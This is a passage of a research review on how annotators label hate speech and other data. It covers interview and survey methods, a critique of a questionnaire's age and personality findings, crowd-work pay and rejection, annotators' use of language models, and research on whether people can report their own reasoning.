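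The researchers compared each annotator's explanations for the caption and the photograph on the 170 statements where the pattern of disagreement had changed between the two, giving 850 pairs of explanations. In 234 pairs, the annotator kept the same label and gave a similar reason. In another 157, the annotator kept the label but gave a different reason. These annotators were not necessarily being inconsistent, since the evidence had changed from a caption to a photograph, but anyone who saw only the labels would have missed the change in their reasons. Annotators were also fairly confident when they disagreed. Their average confidence was 4.67 out of 6 where they split three to two over a caption, compared with 5.39 where all five agreed.

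A related analysis, *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), sorted annotators' typed explanations in two datasets by the kind of reasoning they contained. Annotators who reasoned the same way were likely to choose the same label, but choosing the same label was weaker evidence of the same reasoning. Annotators also had individual habits of reasoning, which could lead them to label the same text differently. If crowd workers have such habits when they label hate speech, some differences that look like effects of attitude could come from how people approach the task, as with the interviewees in Study 2 who scanned for keywords.

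A typed explanation can even reveal an assumption that nobody thought to ask about. In another version of the web search task, Kutlu and colleagues had a second worker review the first worker's label and explain their verdict in their own words. In one case, the searcher was looking for dogs to adopt, and the page listed rescue dogs in Australia. The first worker labelled the page "definitely relevant". The reviewer lowered this to "probably relevant", explaining that the searcher probably wanted an American organisation. The description of the search mentioned no country. The researchers could not have learned from a pasted excerpt that the reviewer was thinking about location.

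An interviewer can ask what someone meant by a written reason, such as whether "exclusive" is a compliment, or whether "Women" was a protest, a joke or an attempt to get to the next page. Riedler and colleagues had to mark some pairs of explanations as unclear because they were too brief or too general to compare, and could not resolve them afterwards. Participant 10's unfinished comment would also have stayed unclear if she had not agreed to an interview. However, interviewees have to rely on memory, and may give a better reason than the one they had at the time. People can invent explanations in writing too, but they have less time to do so while they are still looking at the text.

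The two methods work well together if the written reasons come first. Researchers can collect a short typed reason for every label, then use the interviews to ask about reasons that are unclear or that contradict the label. Arzberger and colleagues chose their interview questions in much this way. With more than five interviewees, they could have asked several people about the same sentence, or put the same question to workers who wrote a lot and workers who wrote one word.

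### Interviews after labelling the same texts twice

Some recent projects have people label the same texts twice before interviewing them. This helps researchers tell lasting differences between annotators from passing moods or slips, which was not possible in either the study of slurs or the one on fairness.

For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), three annotators scored how subjective texts were. Four months later, two of them were each paid €250 to score 250 of the texts again, and then gave short interviews about what had influenced their scores. For most of these texts, one annotator's original score had been more than 50 points from the average of the other two. The researchers did not tell the annotators this, because people who know that a text is controversial may move towards the middle of the scale or defend their earlier position.

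*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports a study in which annotators labelled attempts at social influence in the same texts twice. The researchers then interviewed five of them, one from each group in the study. They asked 13 open questions, mainly about how the annotators' interpretations, speed and confidence had changed. These questions suit a study of learning, but they invite people to describe progress. An annotator whose second label was no better than the first would have little reason to say so unless the interviewer showed them both labels.

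Another option is to let annotators question one another. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, annotators discussed the sentences they disagreed on, and the researchers used their notes from the discussions to decide which labels were missing, redundant or unclear. One of the researchers had also done some of the annotation, and so could recognise difficulties that an outsider might not think to ask about. But a group discussion puts pressure on anyone who is alone in their view, because they have to defend it in front of the people who disagree.

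Anonymous workers on a platform are harder to study in these ways because the researchers must find the same people again after weeks or months and persuade them to talk. Repeating part of the task is easier to arrange than an interview, and it would make any interviews more useful because the interviewer could show a worker two different labels they gave the same tweet and ask what changed.

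## Studies that interview first and measure labels afterwards

Researchers who interview first don't have to find the same workers twice, because they finish the interviews before they write the labelling task. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, used this design to study why people disagree about hate speech. They built a questionnaire for rating posts and concluded that age and personality substantially influenced the ratings. The questionnaire is a useful idea, but the published statistics do not support the conclusion about age and only weakly support the one about personality.

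### From 98 definitions to 39 statements

Sang and Stanton first collected 98 definitions of hate speech from academic papers, laws and online platforms, and listed the elements they contained. In October 2020 they held seven semi-structured interviews of about half an hour each with researchers who had experienced online hate speech or whose work related to it. Sang and Stanton asked what the interviewees considered hate speech, what made a particular example feel hateful and how they had reacted to it. They then coded the answers into themes, matched these to the elements from the definitions and added any theme the definitions lacked.

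Ten hate speech researchers then sorted cards with the themes written on them into groups they chose themselves. Sang and Stanton merged similar groups into eight facets of hate speech: speaker, target, content, context, impact, intention, language style and a miscellaneous category. Card sorting limits the influence of any one analyst, but the paper does not report how closely the ten researchers agreed. It also does not report which themes came from the interviews rather than the definitions, so it is hard to tell what the interviews added.

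The questionnaire covered only content, target and impact. The same ten experts wrote statements for these facets and judged whether each was clear and relevant, which left 39 statements, such as "This post encourages violence". The survey used one hateful and one neutral social media post. Its 170 respondents, most of them from Prolific, took part in rounds of 50 and 120, with slight wording changes between them.

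### From 39 statements to five factors

Many of the 39 statements overlap. Someone who thinks a post encourages violence will probably also think it threatens violence. Factor analysis groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together and treats each group as reflecting one underlying judgement, called a factor. A statement's loading measures how closely its ratings follow the factor. In an exploratory analysis, the groups come from the data, while in a confirmatory analysis, the researcher specifies the groups and tests how well they fit.

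The exploratory analysis suggested five factors, which together accounted for about 46% of the variation in the ratings. Sang and Stanton then removed statements that fitted poorly until 13 were left. The table follows their account of what they removed and the size of their final model.

| Factor | Statements kept |
|---|---|
| Violence tendency | Three of these four: the post encourages violence; threatens violence towards a specific group; attacks someone; could cause a public safety problem |
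| Showing fear | The writer probably dislikes transgender people; probably fears foreigners; probably fears women |
| Impact, insult and slander | Two from a group about distorting facts, stereotyping, unfair criticism and damage to reputations |
| Groundless accusation | The target has done nothing to provoke the attack; cannot address the writer's problem; is powerless to address the writer's concern |
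| Moral violation | The post shows intolerance; shows a lack of respect for others |

One sentence in the paper assigns the two moral violation statements to "impact" instead, so the boundary between those factors is uncertain.

The meaning of "groundless accusation" seems to have changed during this process. It began as a theme under content, and Sang and Stanton define it as a claim of wrongdoing that is untrue or unsupported. The experts wrote four statements for it, and three remained. The two with the highest loadings (0.84 and 0.78) concern whether the target can do anything about the writer's problem. A false claim that a minister takes bribes is a groundless accusation, but a reader may well think the minister could address it. The factor has kept its name, but it now seems to measure something closer to the target's helplessness.

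Sang and Stanton apparently used the same 170 people's answers to find the factors, choose the statements and test the final model. The model fits well, but partly because they removed whatever did not fit. A new sample would be a fairer test.

### Did older and younger people judge the posts differently?

Sang and Stanton next tested for measurement invariance, meaning that a questionnaire works the same way in different groups. The tests treat each rating as a sum:

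rating = starting point + (loading × factor) + unexplained remainder

For the statement "This post attacks someone", the factor is how much violence a person sees in the post. The starting point is the rating we would expect from someone with an average score on that factor. The remainder is everything else that affects the rating, such as a misreading or an odd interpretation of "attacks".

Researchers require more and more parts of this equation to be equal across groups, and check each time whether the model fits significantly worse. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, describe the usual four stages. Sang and Stanton's results for age were:

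| Stage | What must be equal in both groups | Result for age |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements belong to which factor | Baseline for the other tests |
| Weak | Loadings | Passed (p = 0.36) |
| Strong | Loadings and starting points | Passed (p = 0.82) |
| Strict | All of these, plus the spread of the remainders | Failed (p = 0.00003) |

The tests showed no sign that the statements related to the factors differently in the two age groups, or that people who saw the same amount of violence gave different average ratings because of their age. The groups differed in how widely individual ratings scattered around those averages. A failure of the strong test would have been more relevant because, as *Working Adults' Intentions to Participate in Microlearning* explains, it can mean that a norm within one group leads its members to rate a statement systematically higher or lower.

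Sang and Stanton acknowledge that such patterns "do not directly tell us" how people's beliefs about hate speech differ, but then write that older respondents expressed different beliefs about content that advocates violence or makes groundless accusations. The strict test cannot show this, because wider scatter in one group could come from careless answers, a confusing statement or a real variety of opinion within the group. The paper also does not report which group's ratings scattered more. Failing this test is not unusual. *An Assessment of the Reliability and Validity of the PERMA Well-Being Scale*, which also compared younger and older respondents, notes that experts consider equal remainders unreasonable to expect.

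Researchers can ask more directly whether older people saw more violence in the posts by comparing the groups' average scores on the factor. Tse and colleagues show that this comparison can still be made when scatter is unequal if the ratings have three or more options, but Sang and Stanton do not report one. Averaging the raw ratings would be riskier because, in simulations by Tse and colleagues, unequal scatter could then produce false differences between groups almost 20% of the time.

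Passing the tests is not strong evidence that the age groups understood the statements in the same way. Of the 170 respondents, 143 were aged 18 to 33 and 27 were older. The least restricted model estimates 49 quantities for each group, which is more than the number of people in the older group. According to *Factor Structure and Measurement Invariance of the Spanish Burnout Inventory Among Professionals*, tests can miss real differences when group sizes are very unequal.

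Another difficulty is that Sang and Stanton used two posts, one neutral and one hateful, and do not explain whether everyone rated both. The difference between two of their fit statistics, AIC and BIC, depends on the sample size and implies 170 sets of ratings, or one per person. If each person rated only one post, the share who saw the hateful one may have differed between age groups. Most people would give a neutral post low ratings for violence, while ratings of a hateful post have more room to vary. An uneven split could therefore make the scatter differ even if age had no effect.

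Age may still affect how people label hate speech. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) compared the labels of different groups directly and found that teenagers and young adults tended to underestimate hate relative to other annotators, while middle-aged and older people overestimated it. This comparison is much better evidence for an effect of age than a failed strict test.

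### Personality groups split at the median

The evidence on personality has similar problems. Respondents completed a questionnaire with only two items for each Big Five trait, much shorter than the one Hettiachchi and colleagues used. Sang and Stanton then divided people into high and low groups at the median of each trait. This puts someone just above the median in the same group as the highest scorer, and in a different group from someone just below the median. For a normally distributed trait, such a split weakens a correlation by about a fifth.

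All five traits failed the strict test on the full questionnaire, and Sang and Stanton report nine further significant differences on individual factors. Nine is too many to attribute to chance unless they ran a great many tests. But these results again seem to concern scatter, so careless answering, which may have caused some of the correlations in Study 1, could also have produced some of these differences.

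Sang and Stanton report the full sequence of tests for only one pair of trait and factor, conscientiousness and violence tendency. The strong test failed for this pair, with a p-value of 0.047. This is the clearest sign in the paper that people with different personalities used the statements differently on average, but the result would not be significant after correcting for even two tests, and they report no correction.

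A later study, *P1SCO* (2026), did correct for multiple tests. It compared annotators' Big Five scores with how often they chose labels for social aspects of a text, such as "knowledge" or "support", and found only small correlations. This does not contradict Sang and Stanton, because they studied hate speech, but it gives little reason to expect personality to have a large effect on labels in general.

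### More than yes or no

The better argument for this design is that a rating questionnaire can reveal judgements that a yes-or-no label hides. Suppose two workers read "Now go and make dinner" and only one labels it hate speech. If both rate it high for disrespect and low for violence, they probably differ only in where they set the threshold for that label. If their disrespect ratings are far apart, they have read it differently.

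Larger projects have found such distinctions useful. *It's Not Just Hate* (2022) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 immigration tweets, with six labels for different aspects of incivility and intolerance. Models trained on it matched or outperformed other models on standard tests.

Sang and Stanton's questionnaire is a less developed version of this idea. Three pairs of its factors had correlations above 0.75, so people who gave a high score on one factor in a pair usually gave a high score on the other. This may be because the survey had only two posts, one hateful and one neutral, which differed in nearly every respect and so made different judgements look alike. The results also don't include respondents' yes-or-no labels, so they cannot show which factors lead someone to call a post hate speech.

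Crowd workers had no part in choosing the statements, because they entered the study only as survey respondents, after researchers had supplied the themes, sorted them and written the questions. The questionnaire also omitted important facets. It had no statement about context, although all nine workers in Study 2 complained about the lack of it and the experts' card sorting also produced a "context" facet. Respondents also could not indicate that they were guessing what a requester wanted or relying on a rule from an earlier task.

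Researchers could catch some of these omissions by testing the draft questions on workers. In a cognitive interview, people explain how they understand each question as they answer it. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), which concerns how predictable people find computer systems, began with interviews with the intended users and then tested its draft questionnaire on 25 crowd workers. Some said they felt neutral but chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, where the neutral answer is 4. The researchers then labelled every point on the scale in words and interviewed five more crowd workers about the new version. In a labelling study, a mistake like this could be mistaken for a difference in attitudes.

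### Labels written with people who face abuse

In *The Uli Dataset*, Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023) gave the people who would do the labelling a larger role. Their project produced software that hides abusive tweets from the person receiving them. They interviewed or held focus groups with more than thirty activists and researchers in South Asia, who stressed that whether a tweet is abusive depends on who is speaking, to whom, and what is happening at the time. Participants also accepted that the software might hide too much, because it would hide tweets only from the user and not from the whole platform. Other groups might have wanted a narrower definition of abuse.

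Four team members turned these discussions into draft labels over three months. Then pairs of annotators, most of them active in gender research or activism, labelled a hundred posts and discussed their disagreements, repeating the exercise two or three times. They found that each annotator had been imagining a context. An annotator who pictured a woman receiving a general insult might label it gendered abuse, while one who pictured a man might not. The team therefore split the question "Is the post gendered abuse?" into two, one for posts directed at a person of marginalised gender and one for posts that are not.

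At least one annotator answered the two questions differently for 6,058 of about 23,000 posts, roughly a quarter of the dataset. Agreement was modest, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.26 for English to 0.41 for Tamil on the question about directed posts, and from 0.40 to 0.49 on the other question. Arora and colleagues do not give comparable figures from before the split, so we can't tell whether it improved agreement.

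The new wording may also have caused confusion. In one passage, Arora and colleagues describe the question about directed posts as the broader of the two, but it seems to be the narrower one in the final task descriptions. One Hindi annotator marked 412 posts as abuse when not directed at a person of marginalised gender but as harmless when directed at one, which is hard to explain unless they understood the questions differently.

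### Testing what the annotators said

The most informative later study also tested whether the interviewees' explanations could improve other people's labels. In *Closing the Knowledge Gap in Designing Data Annotation Interfaces*, Ara, Salemi and colleagues (2024) worked with volunteers from community emergency teams in the United States. Four beginners each labelled 1,000 tweets about Hurricane Ian as relevant to transport, to damaged infrastructure, to both or to neither. The researchers counted the expert as right on 459 of the 909 disputed tweets, the beginners as right on 392 and neither as right on 58.

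The researchers then went through 50 tweets with the beginners, concentrating on their mistakes and asking why they had chosen each label. One had labelled a tweet as relevant to transport because it mentioned a car, and estimated that he chose by keywords about 70% of the time. Ara and colleagues found that the two main causes of error were misleading words and context that only someone with experience would recognise. They designed an interface that warned annotators about ambiguous words and showed a short explanation, written by a language model, of what a beginner might miss.

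Thirteen new volunteers each labelled 40 tweets with this interface, 40 with one that highlighted relevant words and 40 with one that gave reasons for and against a label. Average accuracy was 57%, 57% and 54% respectively, with no significant differences. The tweets were difficult ones that earlier beginners had got wrong. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because half of the correct answers were "yes". The new interface had an advantage, because Ara and colleagues had used the same set of tweets to generate its hints.

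The volunteers nevertheless rated it highest for accuracy, at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 3.1 for highlighting and 3.8 for reasons. They also rated it the most efficient, although they finished more than six minutes sooner with highlighting. If Ara and colleagues had relied on these opinions alone, they would have concluded that the interviews had led to better labels.

The beginners may still have been right about why they made mistakes, because the hints may have been poor and an experiment with 13 people can miss a moderate improvement. One volunteer mentioned links in the tweets that annotators could not open. Letting half of a new group open those links would test the missing-context explanation more directly than asking a language model to describe the context.

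## Surveys and fieldwork on the conditions of annotation work

Labels may depend on the terms on which people work, as well as on how difficult misleading words and missing context make the task. Several of the nine workers in Study 2 said they followed instructions because they wanted to be paid. Researchers who study annotation as a job have heard similar things from many more workers, both on Mechanical Turk and in companies that supply labels. Their work explains why someone might choose a label they don't believe in, but it does not measure how often this happens.

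### A survey of Mechanical Turk workers

For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) read a Reddit forum for Mechanical Turk workers and then posted a survey on Mechanical Turk as a paid task. The survey took about ten minutes and paid $2.50. Respondents were in the United States and needed at least 100 completed tasks and an approval rate of 97%. The researchers received 207 responses in a week and dropped 59 as spam or incomplete after reading the free-text answers. That leaves 148, although the published percentages fit a total of 152.

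The researchers therefore discarded 29% of the responses, even though all the workers had high approval rates. In Study 1, attention checks removed only nine of 118 workers, or 8%. Study 1 required workers to have more experience, and some of the 59 responses were just unfinished, but the difference suggests that reading typed answers catches careless workers whom attention checks miss. This makes it more plausible that careless answers affected the correlations in Study 1.

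When asked what would have helped with confusing questions, such as subjective ratings, about 69% of the survey's respondents wanted to know the purpose of the question, 50% wanted more context and 35% wanted to know which platform would use the labels. One respondent complained that requesters give only "super basic, obvious examples".

The median respondent would not work for less than $12 an hour. About 73% said a bonus would make them try harder, and 49% said higher pay would. But very high pay made workers rush to finish as many tasks as they could before others took them. About 70% said they earned more on Mechanical Turk than they would elsewhere, which is hard to believe given that Huang and colleagues cite a 2018 study that put median earnings there at $1.77 an hour. Perhaps better-paid workers were more likely to respond, or many people misread the question.

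### What a rejection costs

The lost payment for a rejected task was usually small, but the damage to the worker's approval rate could be much more serious. If a worker had 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections, and one requester then rejected a batch of 60, the worker's approval rate would fall to 94.3%, too low for Study 1. Getting back to 95% would take another 140 approved tasks, and getting back to 99% would take 4,940.

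Such batches did occur. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, lists mass rejections among the problems workers brought to Turkopticon, the worker-run organisation where she was an organiser. Many better-paid tasks were open only to people with 5,000 approved tasks. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, estimated how long it took to reach that number, using reports from workers on Reddit. The median was 2.25 months, which at 20 hours a week is almost 200 hours of mostly badly paid work. The estimate is based on only a few posts, but it suggests that a worker who needed 4,940 more approvals had nearly all of that work to do again.

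Requesters used these filters because they seemed to work. Kummerfeld tested them on two tasks. In the first, 216 workers marked every mention of a particular person or thing in a document, and in the second, 224 workers rated how positive a text was. On the first task, fewer than a quarter of workers with approval rates below 99% reached a good score. Among workers above 99%, those with more approved tasks did better. The groups had only about 15 people each, and some of the advantage may have come from experienced workers leaving a task they expected to do badly on. 657 people opened the first task and returned it without finishing, and returns were more common in the groups that scored well.

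Kummerfeld could score workers on both tasks against reference answers. In hate speech labelling, a high approval rate could also mean that a worker is good at predicting what requesters want. Filtering for such workers would bring labels closer to the requester's opinion, which is a problem for a researcher who wants the workers' own opinions.

Fear of rejection also affects how long workers appear to spend on a task. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 22% said a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. When a task had a minimum time, 42% spent the extra time on other things. One forum user finished a survey, "made some lunch", checked messages and then submitted it. A long completion time is therefore poor evidence that a worker read carefully.

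### Who decides what a label means

Annotation companies have managers who can answer questions, so their workers get more help with unclear instructions. Miceli and colleagues did their fieldwork at two such companies. The one in Buenos Aires paid its roughly 200 employees, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia paid about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, by the picture or by the annotation.

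At both companies, annotators usually took their doubts to a superior rather than settling them with colleagues. In Buenos Aires, a question could pass from the annotator to a reviewer, a team leader, a quality analyst and finally the client. When Miceli and colleagues asked people at the companies what quality meant, the answers amounted to doing what the client expects.

In one project, annotators had to work without such guidance. A potential client of the Buenos Aires company wanted staff to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station, but left them to choose the categories. They soon disagreed about whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. The quality analyst explained that they "try to guess what the client would value the most". No one risked losing pay over a single label, but the company had its own reason to guess because it was competing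 for a contract.

Elisabeth, a reviewer at the same company, described an earlier project in which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client told the team it was wrong. She concluded that "I had been wrong all along". Unlike P-8 in Study 2, who kept her opinion and labelled against it, Elisabeth changed her mind. A dataset would not show this difference, but it matters for the claim that workers suppress their values, because Elisabeth no longer had a conflicting view to suppress.

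Some annotators saw no difficulty in labelling. A client of the Sofia company asked annotators to label the sex, age group and ethnicity of people in photographs, choosing from seven ethnicities. Ali, who managed the project, said "Everything is clear!" and recalled that no annotator had asked him a question about it. Miceli and colleagues did not compare the labels, so we don't know whether the annotators all found the same things clear. Many of the Sofia interviewees spoke limited English, which may have made their answers sound simpler and more confident than their thinking was.

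Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, found a similar hierarchy in India. Between December 2020 and July 2021 they interviewed 25 annotators, ten people who ran or managed annotation projects in several countries, and twelve engineers, researchers and managers who used the labels. Most of the annotators worked on images for self-driving cars. Annotators had daily targets, which companies often raised as soon as most people could meet them. One annotator's target rose from 30 images to 65. Three rounds of checks usually brought accuracy, as judged by the checkers, to about 98% before delivery.

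In one case, annotators had labelled the grass beside a road, and the client rejected the work because they had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction the guidelines had not mentioned. One annotator objected that the distinction was sometimes irrelevant, since a car would never drive on ground behind a fence, but his superiors took this for laziness. The people who used the labels were unlikely to hear such objections, because they had no direct contact with annotators and mostly did not know who the annotators were or how they worked.

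### From an unclear instruction to a label

These accounts fit together as a sequence. Suppose a Mechanical Turk worker reads the reply "Cute. Now go and make dinner" and finds it rude but not hateful, and the instructions do not cover jokes. The worker could message the requester, but this takes time and may get no answer. A label that the requester considers wrong could leave the worker unpaid and lower their approval rate. The worker therefore tries to guess the requester's answer, reasoning that someone who pays for labels of misogyny probably expects to find some. If the worker thinks there is a 70% chance that the requester would choose "hate speech", that label is the safer choice, even though the worker does not find the reply hateful.

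The evidence is strong for the early steps. Workers in all these studies describe unclear instructions, and platform workers describe rejections they considered unfair. The quality analyst in Buenos Aires also spoke directly about guessing. Munir and colleagues call the whole pattern "performative alignment" and write that the threat of non-payment makes workers suppress their own views and guess what the requester wants. They cite three earlier studies for this and add no new measurements. Nobody in this research observed and counted the last step, in which the guess changes the label.

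Guessing what the requester would choose does not necessarily make workers' labels more alike. A conservative worker who expects academics to be easily offended might flag tweets that the academics would not. This would fit the results of Study 1, in which right-leaning workers flagged about twice as many harmless tweets as left-leaning workers did in phase 1. It is a conjecture, because Study 1 did not ask workers what they thought the requester would choose. Researchers could add that question for a few tweets with little effort, to learn whether political groups differ in their own judgement or in their idea of the requester's.

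Employees of annotation companies face a different version of the problem:

| Situation | Mechanical Turk worker | Annotation company worker |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure about a label | Messages the requester, asks on a forum, guesses or returns the task | Asks a superior, who can ask the client |
| The buyer dislikes the label | May lose the payment and part of their approval rate | Usually has to correct it; in India, this did not count towards the daily target |
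| Reason to hurry | Low pay per task and competition for good tasks | Targets and deadlines, with unpaid overtime in India |
| Dislikes the task | Can return it without a penalty | Depends on the manager |

The Sofia freelancers do not fit this division neatly, because they were paid by the piece like platform workers but had a manager to consult. When their labels were inconsistent, the manager called them into the office to agree on an interpretation. The company's founder described the aim as "the standardization of everyone's understanding". Labels from such a company should therefore agree more than labels from strangers on a platform, even if the annotators would have disagreed just as much on their own. The studies cannot confirm this, partly because the company workers mostly labelled cars, roads and faces, which people may agree on more easily than hate speech.

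Interviews and surveys of this kind also cannot show how much guessing affects a dataset. If 90% of workers guess, but only on one tweet in 50, fewer than 2% of the labels are guesses. If 30% of workers guess on half of the tweets, 15% of the labels are guesses. An interviewer would hear about guessing from far more workers in the first case, although it affects far fewer labels. Some guesses will also match what the worker would have chosen anyway, so they won't change the data.

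### Who takes the task

Working conditions also affect who does the labelling. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 36% of respondents said a requester's record of approving work affected whether they started a task, and 40% said it affected how hard they tried. About 24% said offensive content could make them leave a task unfinished. A requester with a poor approval record who posts a hate speech task may therefore get workers who are less careful, less easily upset or more desperate for money, which may change the labels.

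Workers learned about requesters largely from one another. In their fieldwork in India, Gray and colleagues found that workers helped each other with administration, finding good tasks and reliable requesters, and coping with the loneliness of the job. Writing for the magazine In These Times in 2026, Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, recalls in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* that workers exchanged tips on Reddit and Facebook, and that Turkopticon's database grew to more than half a million reviews of requesters.

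Help between workers can affect statistics that treat each label as a separate judgement. If three friends discuss a tweet and all choose "hate speech", a majority vote counts three opinions where there may have been only one, and Krippendorff's alpha rises. But most of the help these sources describe concerned which tasks to take and how to get paid for them, so it is better evidence that workers share information about requesters than that they share answers.

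### False answers about age and gender

Research on annotator bias depends on what workers report about themselves, and many say they sometimes lie. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 52% said that questions about age would cause them to answer untruthfully, 42% said so about gender and 32% about education. Privacy was the main reason, and 80% said they would answer untruthfully if they felt a question violated it. Some also worried that requesters would use their answers against them.

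These figures count people who say that such questions can lead them to lie, so someone who lied once to a suspicious requester counts the same as someone who always lies. They do not show that half of the ages in a typical dataset are false. The figures may also be too high, because some respondents may have ticked boxes without much thought. About 38% said the answer options for age had failed to capture their identity, exactly the same share as for gender, though it is much harder to see how a list of ages could leave someone out than how a list of genders could.

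Even a modest rate of false answers can hide a real difference. Suppose a study has equal numbers of men and women, and 10% of each group report the other gender. The measured difference between the reported groups is then 80% of the true one, because each group includes some people of the other gender. If 20% misreport, it falls to 60%. In phase 1 of Study 1, women flagged 11 percentage points more tweets than men. With 10% misreporting, the true gap would have been about 14 points.

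This calculation assumes that people who lie about their gender label tweets the same way as those who don't. If careless workers are more likely to give false answers, they could instead create a difference between groups. For example, workers who click the first option on every question would all end up in the same gender category, and their careless labels would be counted as that group's.

Huang and colleagues recommend asking for as little personal information as possible, explaining why it is needed and letting people decline. A study of annotator bias has to ask some personal questions, but it could repeat some of them in a later session and check whether the answers match. That would catch people who invent a new answer each time, but not those who lie consistently.

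### The platforms in 2026

Much of this evidence describes a platform that no longer exists. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), and closed the platform two months later. According to Kauffman, more than 500,000 workers had signed up, and the closure affected people in over 200 countries. Most of the workers she encountered heard the news from one another. Amazon emailed users on 27 August, about a month before the closure.

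The number of sign-ups does not show how many people were still active. Pawloski writes in *In These Times* that Amazon had been withdrawing from the business for years, and that workers had been moving to competitors such as Prolific, Appen and Outlier, which were gaining ground. Researchers have also moved to other platforms. The media bias experiment by Wessel and colleagues and the fairness study by Arzberger and colleagues, both published in 2026, recruited people on Prolific.

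Prolific does not let researchers reject work for low accuracy, so workers there have less reason to guess the expected answer, but they may not trust a researcher to tell carelessness from an unusual opinion. People who came from Mechanical Turk may also have kept their habits, as P-4 did when she applied a definition of hate speech from earlier jobs. Findings about rejection on Mechanical Turk are therefore a reason to ask Prolific workers the same questions, since their answers may differ.

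### Answers from a language model

Workers can now also get their answers from software. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text. That estimate could be too high or too low for a labelling task today. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, which makes them more tempting to use, and a worker whose software can operate the browser does not need to paste anything into a chatbot. But a model saves a lot of time on summarising, which is slow work, whereas clicking one of two buttons under a tweet takes less time than pasting the tweet into a chatbot.

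The effect on agreement is easier to work out. Suppose workers who label for themselves have an alpha of 0.15, about the same as in phase 1 of Study 1. Now suppose 40% of workers copy their labels from the same model, which always gives the same answer to a tweet, flags the same share of tweets as people do and agrees with a person as often as another person would. About 16% of all pairs of workers (0.4 × 0.4) then agree perfectly, and alpha becomes:

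alpha = 1 − (1 − 0.16) × (1 − 0.15) = 0.29

Agreement has almost doubled, though nobody's opinion of any tweet has changed. A researcher might conclude that the instructions had worked.

Model use would be harder to notice in questionnaires. Careless people tend to give scattered or repetitive answers, which researchers can look for, but a model can answer all 86 questionnaire items in Study 1 consistently and pass the attention checks. If the worker also uses the model for the labels, any correlation between the answers and the labels comes from the model. If the worker answers the questionnaire honestly and copies only the labels from the model, the link between their attitudes and their labels disappears.

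Written reasons are the answers most vulnerable to being generated by a language model, because they take the longest to type. Huang and colleagues found that spam was easiest to spot in required free-text answers, but warned that this would become harder as text generation improved. A model can write a sensible reason for either label, so a well-written explanation is no longer good evidence that the worker thought about the tweet. Researchers can partly guard against this in a live interview by asking workers to expand on a few of their typed reasons without time to prepare. Workers who wrote their own reasons but have forgotten them might also fail this test, so it works best soon after the labelling.

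Munir and colleagues describe a shift towards projects in which a model generates a label and a person checks it. They report that workers are much more likely to confirm a plausible label than to make the effort to disagree. If the model's label for the reply about dinner is "not hate speech", a worker who is tired, unsure or afraid of having work rejected can simply accept it. To study annotator bias in such a project, researchers would need to record the model's label for each item and have some workers label the same items without seeing it.

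## Whether annotators can report how they decided

Interviews about labelling are only useful if people know something about how they reached their answers, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how much they know. Experiments suggest that people often know what they were looking at and trying to do, but are much worse at knowing what changed their answer. For example, a tired worker who accepts a model's label may later sincerely tell an interviewer that they agreed with it.

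### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one study, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by chose which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers tend to hold off until they have seen everything. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer suggested it.

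Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions with a theory about why someone would make that choice. People know that knit and sheerness are good reasons to like stockings, so they assume these were their own reasons. The theory may be right, but a stranger could have given the same answer.

Nisbett tested this idea with Nancy Bellows. Women read an application for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details about the applicant, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and estimated how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings.

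| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with the actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers' reports were accurate for intelligence, but so were the outsiders' guesses, because it is common knowledge that good academic results make a person seem clever. For the other three ratings, readers' reports were largely unrelated to the actual effects but resembled the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report counts as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

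The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each one seems to compare only five pairs of averages, one for each detail. With so few points, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Other psychologists later reanalysed the experiment and argued that it clearly showed readers had some access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

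### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks and when. In their model, people can report whatever they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items. People can lose these items within seconds when their attention moves on. People who think aloud voice the items as they arise, which may slow them down a little but should not change the course of their thinking. If they are asked to explain themselves, they may need information they never paid attention to, so they have to infer it. Ericsson and Simon returned to this distinction in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998).

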